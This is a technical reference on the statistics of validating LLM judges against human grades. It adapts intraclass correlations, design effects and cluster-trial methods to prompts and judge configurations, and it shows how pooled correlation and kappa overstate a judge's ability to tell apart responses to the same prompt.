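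High agreement also makes the ICC hard to estimate. At exactly 100% there is no variance, so the ICC is undefined. Just below that, the estimate depends heavily on how a few disagreements are spread across prompts. For example, if there are four responses per prompt and the judge disagrees with the human on four of 400 responses, agreement is 99%. The ICC is −0.01 if the four disagreements fall on four different prompts, 0.33 if they fall in pairs on two prompts, and 1 if they all fall on one prompt. *Conservative Confidence Intervals for the Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Clustered Binary Data* (2021) reports that the usual large-sample intervals for the ICC are also unreliable when the rate is close to 0 or 100%, and proposes a simulation method instead.

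The ICC of a binary outcome depends on how common the outcome is, so it does not transfer well between judges with different agreement rates. For this reason, *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* (Billot, Copas and colleagues, 2024) recommends estimating the ICC separately in each arm of a trial when the outcome is binary.

With one response per prompt, a prompt-level ICC cannot be estimated because no two responses share a prompt. It is also unnecessary, because the design effect is 1 whatever the correlation. The comparisons may still cluster at a higher level. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that benchmark builders often generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, in which case the family should be the cluster.

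### How many prompts an estimate needs

The published guidance comes from cluster trials, where researchers often estimate the ICC from a small pilot before planning the main study. It mostly warns against small samples without setting a minimum.

Kerry, Eldridge and colleagues simulated pilots with five clusters for a trial that needed 34, in *Is a pilot study useful to determine the size of a cluster randomised trial?* Half of the pilots gave an estimate of 27 clusters or fewer, a tenth gave ten or fewer, and another tenth gave 59 or more. *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (2015), a fuller account of this type of simulation, concludes that pilots will usually be too small to estimate the ICC precisely enough. The average pilot has only eight clusters, according to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*.

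Lewis and Julious (2021), in *Sample sizes for cluster-randomised trials with continuous outcomes*, show how imprecisely eight clusters estimate the ICC. With 20 people in each cluster and an estimated ICC of 0.05, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.275 by Searle's method, which is based on the ratio of the two mean squares. Four clusters of 40 contain the same number of people but give an interval from 0 to 0.514. The interval also depends on the method used, and a simpler normal approximation puts the upper limit for the eight clusters at 0.149.

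Searle's method gives the following intervals for a validation set with four responses per prompt and an estimated ICC of 0.3. It assumes normally distributed data, so the intervals are only a rough guide for agreement indicators.

| Prompts | Responses | 95% interval for the ICC | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.01 to 0.68 | 38 to 13 |
| 30 | 120 | 0.12 to 0.51 | 88 to 47 |
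| 100 | 400 | 0.20 to 0.41 | 251 to 179 |

An ICC estimated from 30 prompts is very uncertain, so a team that wants to rely on its own estimate should aim for something closer to 100. The familiar threshold of 30 clusters applies to tests and confidence intervals for the treatment effect. Billot and colleagues give it as the number below which mixed models and estimating equations typically need small-sample corrections.

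For the six-prompt pilot, the interval is about 0.30 to 0.93, so its 24 comparisons could be equivalent to between six and 13 independent ones. Larger clusters do not make up for having few prompts. If Ping and colleagues had estimated their ICC of 0.05 from their 480 trials on ten questions, the interval would have been roughly 0.01 to 0.18, and the effective sample size between about 50 and 300.

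A team with few prompts can report its results for a range of ICCs. It can also average the indicators within each prompt and analyze the averages. Billot and colleagues note that this removes the need to model the correlation.

### Typical values

Trial designers can also borrow ICCs from earlier studies. Kerry and colleagues say that ICCs for patient outcomes in primary care are usually below 0.05, and *Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial* describes ICCs as often less than 0.03. In Martin and colleagues' data, the median ICC on the proportion scale was 0.028 for clinical measurements split at a threshold, such as high blood pressure, and 0.003 for new diagnoses, such as stroke. Some ICCs are much larger, and Lewis and Julious cite a range from below 0.001 to above 0.8.

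Intraclass correlations among patients at the same medical practice are poor guides to how a judge's agreement with humans varies between prompts, because those patients are different people who share a doctor, whereas responses to one prompt all attempt the same task.

The variances in Zhu and colleagues' study give a rough estimate of the correlation between judges' grades of two responses to the same prompt. After allowing for each judge's average leniency, it is between 0.32 and 0.50 on MT-Bench, depending on the model that wrote the responses, but only 0.07 to 0.14 on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health support sessions. Grades vary less from prompt to prompt on MindEval, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its use of the same grading criteria for every prompt.

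Those correlations are between grades, and the ICC of agreement could be higher or lower. But they show that clustering by prompt can be ten times as strong as in a typical primary-care trial and varies greatly between benchmarks. An assumed ICC such as 0.05 therefore needs support from the judge's own data.

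## Working from averages per prompt and judge configuration

A team choosing a judge usually tries several configurations on the same prompts. An ICC from one configuration measures how its disagreements with humans cluster, but not whether another configuration would disagree with humans on the same prompts. Trial statisticians face a similar question when each cluster has results from several time periods. One of their methods averages the results for each cluster in each period, then estimates the correlations between individuals from those averages.

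A validation set could be reduced in the same way, to one average for each prompt under each configuration. No published study appears to have done this for agreement between judges and humans, so the idea is still a proposal. Ping and colleagues come closest with their design effect for judge-rater agreement, but they used a single ICC and did not average by configuration. One of the trial formulas also has to change to suit most validation sets.

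### The stepped wedge trial

In a stepped wedge trial, all clusters start without the new treatment and switch to it at randomly chosen times until every cluster has it. The design suits a health service that intends to introduce a treatment everywhere but cannot do so all at once. Researchers usually measure outcomes in every cluster in every period, so the data form a grid with a row for each cluster and a column for each period.

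The stepped wedge method of Li and colleagues grew out of a trial in Washington State. Twenty-three county health jurisdictions adopted a programme in four waves between 2007 and 2010. The programme let patients with chlamydia or gonorrhoea take treatment to their sexual partners. Surveys before the first wave and between waves recorded infections among women aged 14 to 25, with different women surveyed each time.

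Two ICCs describe the clustering in such a trial. The within-period ICC is the correlation between two women from the same county in the same period, and the between-period ICC is the correlation when their periods differ. An earlier method estimated both from every pair of women in a county. The largest county had 5,393 women, or about 14.5 million pairs. Using one average for each of the five periods reduces that to ten pairs.

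### From averages to correlations

The analyst starts by averaging the outcomes in each cell of the grid and modelling the expected value of each average. In the trial, that expected value depends on the period and on whether the county has adopted the programme.

The next step is to write the variances and covariances of the averages in terms of the two ICCs:

variance of a cell mean = v × [1 + (n − 1) × w] / n

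covariance of two cell means = √(v₁ × v₂) × b

Here n is the number of women in the cell, w is the within-period ICC and b is the between-period ICC. For a yes-or-no outcome with expected rate A, v is A(1 − A), and v₁ and v₂ are its values in the two periods. The variance formula contains the design effect. The covariance formula does not depend on cell size, because the correlation between any two women in different periods is b.

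It remains to find the values of w and b that best fit the observed averages. If d is the difference between a cell mean and its expected value, and g is (n − 1)/n, the solutions are:

w = sum of [g × v × (d² − v/n)] / sum of [g² × v²]

b = sum of [d₁ × d₂ × √(v₁ × v₂)] / sum of [v₁ × v₂]

The sums for w run over all cells, and the sums for b run over all pairs of cells in the same cluster. Subtracting v/n removes the chance variation, as in analysis of variance. The fitted rates depend on w and b, so the software alternates between estimating the rates and estimating the ICCs until both converge.

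With few clusters, the deviations d tend to be too small. Li and colleagues correct for this by enlarging the squares and products of the deviations according to each cluster's leverage, which measures how strongly the cluster pulls the fitted values towards its own data. They tested the correction on simulated trials with five periods and 50 to 150 people per cell. The table shows the average error in each ICC estimate, as a percentage of the true value, when the true ICCs were 0.03 within periods and 0.015 between them.

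| Clusters | Within-period ICC, uncorrected | Within-period ICC, corrected | Between-period ICC, uncorrected | Between-period ICC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −13.9% | −0.5% | −10.7% | −1.5% |
| 24 | −6.8% | −0.2% | −4.6% | 0.0% |
| 36 | −5.0% | −0.6% | −4.2% | −1.2% |

Confidence intervals for the ICCs often contained the true value less than 95% of the time, although the correction helped. Li and colleagues suggest that 30 to 40 clusters may be enough for the within-period ICC and that the between-period ICC may need more. They simulated only ICCs up to 0.1 and cells of at least 25 people, so these numbers are only a rough guide for a validation set with four responses per cell.

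Li and colleagues prove that averages are as informative as individual outcomes for estimating the treatment effect in a large trial, provided that the analyst correctly specifies the correlations between the averages.

### Prompts as clusters and configurations as periods

The trial's grid translates to judging as follows:

| Trial | Validation set |
|---|---|
| Cluster | Prompt |
| Period | Judge configuration |
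| Person | Response |
| Infected or not | Agreement indicator |
| Cluster-period mean | Cell mean: the agreement rate for one prompt under one configuration |
| Within-period ICC | Within-configuration ICC |
| Between-period ICC | Between-configuration ICC |

The within-configuration ICC, w, is the ICC from the earlier sections, where a single configuration grades every response. The between-configuration ICC, b, is the correlation between the agreement indicators of two responses to the same prompt when a different configuration grades each one.

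A validation set has no treatment, so the expected value of a cell mean is simply the configuration's overall agreement rate. If all cells have n responses and all configurations have the same agreement rate, the solutions shrink to:

w = (n × average d² / v − 1) / (n − 1)

b = average of d₁ × d₂ / v

The six-prompt pilot is the first configuration. A hypothetical second configuration grades four new responses to each prompt and matches the human on 4, 4, 4, 1, 0 and 3 of them. Both configurations have an agreement rate of 0.667, so v is 0.222.

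| Prompt | Cell mean, configuration 1 | Cell mean, configuration 2 | d₁ × d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.035 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.278 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.056 |
| Sum | | | 0.521 |

The average product is 0.521 / 6 = 0.087, so b = 0.087 / 0.222 = 0.39. The second configuration has the same set of agreement rates as the first, so w is still 0.63, or 0.82 after the small-sample correction. That correction multiplies the squares and products by 6/5 here and raises b to 0.47. With 100 prompts the factor would be 100/99, which hardly matters.

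The ratio b/w is the share of the prompt clustering that remains when the configuration changes. Trial statisticians call it the cluster autocorrelation, as in *Cluster randomized crossover trials with very few clusters but multiple periods* (2026). If the within-configuration ICC is the same for two configurations, the ratio is also the correlation between a prompt's underlying agreement rates under them. In the pilot it is about 0.6, with or without the correction, but six prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate. In Washington the ICCs were 0.0072 within periods and 0.0038 between them, so roughly half of the clustering by county carried over between periods.

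A ratio near 1 means that the prompts that are hard for one configuration are hard for the others too. The cause could be an ambiguous task, unreliable human grades or a knowledge gap that all the judges share. Rewording the judge instruction would probably not help much. A ratio near 0 means that different prompts are hard for each configuration.

### Ordered and unordered configurations

Using a single b for every pair of configurations is a simplification. Li and colleagues also fit a version in which the correlation fades with time, replacing b with w × fᵗ, where t is the number of periods between the two measurements and f is a decay factor between 0 and 1. For the Washington trial they estimated f at 0.72, which would leave about a quarter of the within-period correlation after four periods. But the standard error of f was 0.30, and by their measure the fading and constant correlations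 fit almost equally well.

Exponential decay could suit dated versions of one judge if each release changes its behaviour a little. Kishore warns that companies update their models without notice, so a team would need to record version identifiers and dates. Exponential decay could still fit poorly if one major release changed the judge more than several minor ones. *A Generalized Multiple-Intervention Stepped Wedge Design Framework for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Levy and Yamal, 2026) describes a more flexible structure for trials, called Toeplitz, which estimates a separate correlation for each gap in time. But it also treats all pairs of neighbouring versions alike.

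Exponential decay makes no sense for configurations without a natural order. If a team compared three judge instructions and listed them alphabetically, the model would force a weaker correlation between the first and third than between the first and second, so renaming the instructions would change the estimates.

Some pairs of unordered configurations can still be more alike than others. With the variances in Kishore's simulation, two grades of the same response have a correlation of about 0.84 if only the judge instruction's wording differs, 0.77 if only the judge model differs and 0.74 if both differ. Kishore chose the variances for illustration, but real configurations that share a model could easily show the same pattern. A team that varies both models and judge instructions can estimate a separate b for each type of pair.

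### When configurations grade the same responses

The trial method assumes that each period has different people. Judge validation usually reuses the same responses across configurations, because human grades are expensive and running another configuration is cheap. For example, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave two judge models the same 40 items under 48 wordings of the judge instruction.

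Shared responses introduce a third correlation, the same-response correlation c, between the agreement indicators of one response under two configurations. It is likely to be well above b, because both configurations grade the same text and the team compares both with the same human grade. If the human misgraded the response, every configuration that graded it correctly will count as disagreeing.

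For pass-or-fail grades, two configurations have the same agreement indicator for a response exactly when they give it the same grade. If both agree with the human 85% of the time, a c of 0.70 therefore means they give the same grade to about 92% of responses.

Medical researchers face the same problem in closed-cohort trials, which follow the same people through every period. *A general method for calculating power for GEE analysis* (Zhang, Preisser and colleagues, 2022) describes a structure with three correlations for these trials. The two-correlation structure is the special case in which b and c are equal. *Design and analysis considerations for cohort stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Li, 2019) notes that two measurements of one person are typically much more highly correlated than measurements of two people in different periods. Li and colleagues developed their averaging method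 for trials with different people in each period and left closed cohorts to future work.

The covariance formula is easy to repair. If two configurations grade the same n responses to a prompt, there are n² ways to pair an indicator from one with an indicator from the other. In n of those pairs, both indicators belong to the same response and have correlation c. The other n(n − 1) pairs involve different responses and have correlation b. Averaging over all the pairs gives:

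covariance of two cell means = v × [c + (n − 1) × b] / n

This assumes that the two configurations have the same agreement rate. If they don't, √(v₁ × v₂) replaces v.

*Sample size and power calculations for open cohort longitudinal cluster randomized trials* (Kasza, Hooper and colleagues, 2020) derives an equivalent formula for trials in which some people stay and others leave. If a share q of the responses is common to both configurations, the covariance is v × [b + q × (c − b) / n]. Setting q to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 gives the original trial formula. The paper also cites two reviews of published stepped wedge trials, which together found 13 trials with partly overlapping participants and a documented or prespecified sample size. All 13 appeared to use formulas that allow only one measurement per person.

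Suppose there are four responses per prompt, with w = 0.30, b = 0.20 and c = 0.70. The covariance of two cell means is then:

v × [0.70 + 3 × 0.20] / 4 = 0.325v

In the original formula, this covariance equals v × b, so an analyst who used the formula unchanged would report b as 0.325, which is higher than the within-configuration ICC of 0.30. That would mean that two responses to a prompt get more similar grades from different configurations than from the same one, and that 108% of the clustering remains when the configuration changes, whereas the true share is 67%.

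An estimate of b above w therefore suggests that the configurations may share responses, although sampling error can also produce one when there are few prompts. In larger cells, the estimate may no longer exceed w even if responses are shared. With ten responses per prompt, the unmodified formula, b + (c − b)/n, gives 0.25, and the analyst would reach the plausible but wrong conclusion that 83% of the clustering survives.

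### Why the averages are not enough

Knowing the right formula does not let a team recover b and c from the cell means. With four responses in every cell, the covariance reveals only the total c + 3b, which is 1.3 in the example. Many combinations give that total:

| b | c | Covariance of cell means | Share of clustering that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.325v | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.325v | 67% |
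| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.325v | 83% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.325v | 100% |

The top and bottom rows are the limits. The between-configuration ICC cannot exceed the within-configuration ICC of 0.30 if both configurations have that value. The difference c − b cannot exceed 1 − w, or 0.70, because only that share of the variance lies within prompts. Even with unlimited prompts, the team could not tell from the means whether half or all of the clustering remains when the configuration changes.

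The cell means don't record which responses the two configurations agreed with the human on. If each configuration matches the human on two of the four responses to a prompt, both cell means are 0.5 whether they matched on the same two responses or on opposite ones. With the raw rows, the analyst can estimate c from pairs of indicators for the same response and b from pairs for different responses.

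A team that cannot release its raw rows could also publish, for each prompt and pair of configurations, the number of responses on which both configurations matched the human. Those counts, together with the cell means and cell sizes, are enough to calculate c and then b.

If cells differ in size, comparing small ones with large ones can also, in principle, separate the two correlations, b and c, because the covariance, v × [b + (c − b)/n], falls towards v × b as n grows. This works only if b and c are the same for prompts with few responses as for prompts with many. They may differ, especially if the team collected extra responses to difficult prompts.

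An analyst could also assume a relationship between the correlations. The proportional decay structure that Li uses for cohort trials sets b equal to w × c for any two periods. Under that assumption, the covariance in the example gives a c of 0.68 and a b of 0.21, close to the true values of 0.70 and 0.20. But every row of the table would give these same estimates, which would be wrong for most rows, and an analyst with only the means could not check them.

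### Averaging over several configurations

For some purposes, the team does not need to separate b and c. The precision of average agreement, for example, depends only on the variances and covariances of the cell means, which the team can estimate directly.

In the example, one prompt's cell mean under one configuration has a variance of v × (1 + 3 × 0.30) / 4 = 0.475v. Averaging three configurations that grade the same four responses gives:

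(0.475v + 2 × 0.325v) / 3 = 0.375v

Tripling the number of judge grades cuts the variance by only 21%. If the three cell means were independent, it would fall by two thirds, to 0.158v. Even an unlimited number of similar configurations would leave the variance at 0.325v, because they would all be grading the same four responses against the same human grades.

With 100 prompts and 85% agreement under every configuration, the standard error falls from 2.5 percentage points to 2.2. Treating the 1,200 agreement indicators as independent would give a standard error of 1.0 points, but they provide only as much precision as about 267 independent indicators.

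If each configuration had graded a different set of four responses, the variance of the three-way average would have been 0.292v, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points. This design would have required human grades for 1,200 responses instead of 400.

The average describes the typical agreement rate of the three configurations. It is not the agreement rate of whichever configuration the team deploys, or of a panel whose judges vote on each grade.

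A comparison of two judge configurations is more precise when both grade the same responses. The variance of the difference between two cell means is 2 × (0.475v − 0.325v) = 0.30v with shared responses and 2 × (0.475v − 0.20v) = 0.55v with different ones. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points with shared responses and 2.6 with different ones.

The distinction between b and c matters again when a team plans a larger study. With eight responses per prompt instead of four, the variance of the three-configuration average would be about 0.29v for the top row of the table above and 0.34v for the bottom row. Collecting more responses helps more if the configurations mostly have trouble with the same particular responses than if they have trouble with the same whole prompts.

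### Choosing between averages and raw rows

Averaging was originally meant to reduce computing time, which is rarely a problem in judge validation. Three configurations that each grade four responses produce 12 rows and 66 pairs per prompt, or 6,600 pairs for 100 prompts, which any laptop can handle. Even for trials, Li and colleagues suggest trying the individual-level analysis first and using averages if it takes too long.

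When configurations share responses, a mixed model on the raw rows is usually simpler. In lme4, the formula is `agree ~ configuration + (1 | prompt) + (1 | prompt:configuration) + (1 | response)`, where each response has its own identifier. The configuration term gives each configuration its own agreement rate. The remaining terms split the variance into four parts, from which all three correlations follow:

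| Part of the variance | Share of the total | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | b | 0.20 |
| Prompt and configuration together | w − b | 0.10 |
| Response | c − b | 0.50 |
| Residual | 1 − w − c + b | 0.20 |

This is the model that Kasza and colleagues use for trials, with the prompt in place of the cluster and the response in place of the person. It treats the configurations as a fixed set, which is sensible when there are few. In Kishore's simulation, with three judge models, the 95% interval for the variance between models ran from 0.02 to 4.1. The interval for how much the models reordered the responses was narrower, from 0.13 to 0.19, because 120 responses contributed to it. Similarly, the precision of w, b and c depends mainly on the number of prompts.

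The linear model assumes the same residual variance, v, for every configuration. That is a poor assumption if one configuration matches the human 95% of the time (v = 0.048) and another 70% (v = 0.21). Estimating equations fitted to the raw rows allow each configuration its own v. *geeCRT package* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) documents an R package whose `geemaee` function fits these equations. The analyst must supply a table that classifies every pair of observations. TheAI judge's validation team would need three classes: the two in the package's example, same period and different periods, and a third for pairs from the same response.

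The package's faster function for cell means suits data in which each configuration grades different responses, as can happen when a judge is already in use. Suppose a company's judge grades answers to the same questions every month, people check a fresh sample of those answers, and the company occasionally updates the judge. Each version then grades different responses, just as each survey in Washington sampled different women, so the original formulas apply without the same-response correlation. If the company moved the questions to a new judge a few at a time, in random order, it would be running a stepped wedge trial.

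## Separating agreement within prompts from agreement between prompts

Averages per prompt also show how much of a pooled correlation comes from differences between prompts and how much from differences between responses to the same prompt.

### Splitting the correlation

Write each grade as the average grade for its prompt plus a deviation from that average. The deviations for each prompt add up to zero, so the covariance between the judge's grades and the human's is the sum of two parts:

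pooled covariance = covariance of the prompt averages + average covariance within prompts

Dividing by the standard deviations gives a formula for correlations:

pooled r = √(J × H) × between-prompt r + √((1 − J) × (1 − H)) × within-prompt r

J is the share of the variance in the judge's grades that lies between prompts, and H is the same share for the human grades. If both are 0.8, the between-prompt correlation has a weight of 0.8 in the overall correlation, and the within-prompt correlation has a weight of 0.2.

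The identity also holds for pass-or-fail grades. The prompt averages are then pass rates, and the covariance within a prompt is the share of responses that both graders pass minus the product of their pass rates on that prompt. In the earlier examples, the pooled correlation of 0.8 comes entirely from the between-prompt part for uniform prompts and entirely from the within-prompt part for reversed prompts.

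### Choosing the best of four responses

Landesberg applied this split to a judge that scores each of four responses to a prompt from 0 to 100, so that a system can keep the highest-scoring one. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with responses from two sizes of Llama model. A stored reference score for each response served as the correct grade.

The pooled correlation was 0.471 and the within-prompt correlation 0.267. About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. The weights are therefore √(0.74 × 0.81) = 0.774 and √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.222, and the rest follows:

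- within-prompt part = 0.222 × 0.267 = 0.06
- between-prompt part = 0.47 − 0.06 = 0.41
- between-prompt r = 0.41 / 0.774 = 0.53

Nearly seven eighths of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts, which do not help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

The variance shares of 74% and 81% overstate the ICCs. An average of only four scores varies partly by chance, which adds a quarter of the within-prompt variance to the variance of the averages. Even if the prompts made no difference at all, about 25% of the variance would appear to lie between them. If Landesberg calculated the shares from observed prompt averages, as the definitions in the paper suggest, the correction is:

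ICC = (4 × share − 1) / 3

This gives an ICC of about 0.65 for the judge's scores and 0.75 for the reference scores. The same correction raises the between-prompt correlation from 0.53 to 0.56. Both ICCs are for grades, so they are the wrong ICCs for calculating the design effect for percent agreement.

Landesberg measured the judge's usefulness by its recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that it achieves:

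recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Recovery was 21.0%, meaning that using the judge to choose responses achieved 21.0% of the gain in average reference score that always choosing the best response would achieve over random choice. Other figures in the paper imply average scores of about 0.76 for a random choice, 0.78 for the judge's choice and 0.85 for the best response. The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice.

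If scores were normally distributed and never tied, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, which is 27% here. Ties probably account for much of the shortfall. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs. When the scores differed, the judge's order matched the reference 67.6% of the time. Counting ties as half right reduces that to 55.2%.

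### The reference scores

The reference scores probably came from GPT-5 rather than from people, since *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data set with GPT-5 reference scores. If so, the correlations measure agreement with another language model.

GPT-5 scored each response once, at a setting where its scores can vary from run to run. This noise lowers the within-prompt correlation more than the between-prompt one, because it partly averages out in the mean of a prompt's four responses. If half of the within-prompt variance in the reference scores were noise, the judge's within-prompt correlation with a noise-free reference would be 0.27 / √0.5 = 0.38. Noisy human grades would have the same effect.

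It is also unclear which model was the judge. Landesberg names GPT-5 at temperature 0, the setting that makes output most repeatable. But Landesberg and Narayan report that GPT-5 did not offer that setting and that their judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. Landesberg's results imply that the standard deviation of the judge's scores was 0.58 times that of the reference scores. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, analysed a public sample of the earlier data and found standard deviations of 0.132 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.227 for GPT-5, a ratio that is also 0.58. The pooled correlation of 0.47 may therefore describe how well GPT-4.1-nano agrees with GPT-5, though this would not change the arithmetic of the split.

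### Comparing responses directly

A judge that compares two responses directly has less opportunity to give ties. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs. Scoring each response separately produced ties in 59.8% of pairs and recovered 21.1% of the possible gain, while direct comparison produced ties in 3.9% and recovered 61.2%. However, 500 of the pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad response. If GPT-4.1-nano gave the separate scores and GPT-5 made the comparisons, some of the improvement would also come from GPT-5 being a stronger model and having produced the reference scores.

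In a smaller test, the judge did worse when it compared every pair of the four responses than when it scored each response separately. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts) and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 (40 prompts). The samples are small, but they suggest that direct comparison may not fix weak within-prompt agreement. The 79.8% is hard to reconcile with the main result of 21.0% if GPT-5 was the judge in both.

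### Other judges and other responses

Landesberg repeated the analysis with five judges on 500 of the prompts. All five are now older models.

| Judge | Pooled r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

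The pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, and recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation. If GPT-5 produced the reference scores, GPT-5.2's lead may partly reflect its similarity to GPT-5.

The gap between the pooled and within-prompt correlations should be smaller when less of the variance lies between prompts. Landesberg also used 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, with the correctness of each answer as the reference. Only 30% of the reference variance lay between problems, and the correlation was 0.38 pooled and 0.30 within prompts.

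Within-prompt agreement also depends on how different the responses are. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each of the 5,000 prompts, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. Deliberately bad responses also raise agreement in Sood's sample. The judge gave different scores in 26 of 49 same-prompt pairs and was right in 22 of those 26 (84.6%), but 18 of the 22 included a deliberately bad response. In the other eight of the 26 pairs, the judge was right four times, no better than chance. A validation set should therefore contain responses as close in quality as the ones the judge will have to choose between.

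### Pooled and stratified kappa

Kappa has the same problem when the pass rate differs between prompts or topics. For pass-or-fail grades, agreement beyond chance is exactly twice the covariance between the two sets of grades, so it splits in the same way. In the first example in this reference, a judge and a human graded 400 responses with a kappa of 0.57. Suppose that 75 of the 100 prompts are on easy topics and 25 are on hard ones:

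| | Easy topics | Hard topics | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 265 | 15 | 280 |
| Human passes, judge fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Human fails, judge passes | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Both fail | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Agreement | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 87.5% | 57.5% | 65% |
| Kappa | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The pooled kappa is about twice the kappa for hard topics and nearly three times the kappa for easy ones. Both graders pass far more responses on easy topics, and the pooled calculation counts that shared tendency as agreement beyond chance. The tendency accounts for three quarters of the agreement beyond chance here. Pooled kappa can also be too low if the judge is more lenient on topics where the human passes fewer responses.

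Two graders can have a high pooled kappa even if neither can tell responses to the same prompt apart. *Homogeneity Test of the First-Order Agreement Coefficient in a Stratified Design* gives a formula for the agreement between two raters who share a pass rate on each subject but otherwise grade independently. If each subject is a prompt, the formula implies that their pooled kappa equals the ICC of the grades. With an ICC of 0.3, two graders who passed responses at random, with a probability set by the prompt's difficulty, would have a kappa of 0.3.

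Stratified kappa corrects for this by calculating chance agreement separately for each topic:

stratified kappa = (agreement − average chance agreement) / (1 − average chance agreement)

The average weights each topic by its number of responses. In the example it is 0.75 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 0.575 = 0.80, so stratified kappa is (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

A single figure for agreement is most useful when kappa is similar in every stratum. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* cites several tests for this similarity. Medical researchers can use them when raters work at different hospitals or with patients whose disease differs in severity.

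A low kappa in one stratum can mean that nearly all the grades are the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who decided whether 60 eyes met a breeding standard and agreed on 53 of them. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of those agreements were "yes", but would have been 0.77 if the agreements had been split evenly between "yes" and "no". The counts are therefore worth reporting too. In the easy topics above, the judge passed 20 of the 25 responses that the human failed, which is a real weakness despite the 90% agreement.

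Individual prompts usually have too few responses to calculate kappa for each one, and kappa is undefined if both graders pass every response. A simpler approach is to take every pair of responses to the same prompt where the human passed one and failed the other, and count how often the judge agrees, reverses the order or gives both the same grade.

### Reliability at two levels

Reliability ICCs can also combine differences between prompts with differences within them. Ten Hove and colleagues developed separate coefficients for the two levels. In one of their examples, raters judged the level of tension towards a teacher in pupils' drawings. Raters might agree on which teachers' classes show more tension without agreeing on which pupils within a class do.

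With prompts as the clusters, their model is:

grade = overall mean + prompt + response + grader + prompt × grader + response × grader

The prompt × grader term describes a grader who is unusually strict or lenient on one prompt. It shifts all the responses to that prompt equally, so it doesn't affect their order. The reliability of the order within prompts is therefore:

response variance / (response variance + response × grader variance)

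Suppose the variances are 0.50 for prompts, 0.10 for responses, 0.10 for prompt × grader and 0.30 for response × grader, and the graders are equally strict overall. A coefficient that ignores prompts is (0.50 + 0.10) / 1.00 = 0.60. The reliability within prompts is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, and the reliability of the prompts' order is 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83.

The method is less suitable for a study with one LLM judge and one human rater. In simulations by ten Hove and colleagues, having few raters was the main source of bias and imprecision. The model also treats the raters as a random sample of possible raters, which a human expert and a language model are not. For two raters with yes-or-no grades, ten Hove and colleagues point to a hierarchical kappa that also has a separate value for each level. For numerical scores, the within-prompt correlation is simpler.

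### Ranking whole systems

Many teams use a judge to compare whole systems by their average grades over many prompts, and Landesberg accepts pooled measures for this use. A judge that grades individual responses inaccurately can still rank systems well, because random errors average out.

Suppose two systems answer the same prompts, and human graders score system A higher than system B by an average of 0.2 standard deviations of the per-prompt score difference. The judge's score differences correlate at 0.27 with the human graders', so it scores A higher by an average of only 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.054 standard deviations. The table gives the probability that the judge ranks A first, assuming the differences are normally distributed. The last column adds a judge bias of 0.1 standard deviations towards B.

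| Prompts | Unbiased judge | Judge biased towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 100 | 71% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 7% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

More prompts make an unbiased judge reliable, but they make a biased one more consistently wrong.

Machine translation researchers have long seen weak scoring methods rank systems well. According to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation, had correlations above 0.9 with human scores for whole systems but below 0.5 for individual segments of text. The field therefore reports several correlations, which *Ties Matter* (2023) defines:

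| Name in machine translation | What the correlation compares | Equivalent for an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping | All scores at once | Pooled correlation |
| Group by item | Translations of the same text | Within-prompt correlation |
| Group by system | One system's translations of different texts | Correlation across prompts for one system |
| System level | Average scores of whole systems | Agreement on the ranking of systems |

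A high pooled correlation does not guarantee a good ranking of systems. When all systems answer the same prompts, an easy prompt raises every system's average equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The program mentioned earlier, which scores a translation from the source text alone, is an extreme case. As DiIanni and Deutsch explain, it gives every translation of a text the same score. All systems that translate the same texts therefore get the same average, and the program can't rank them.

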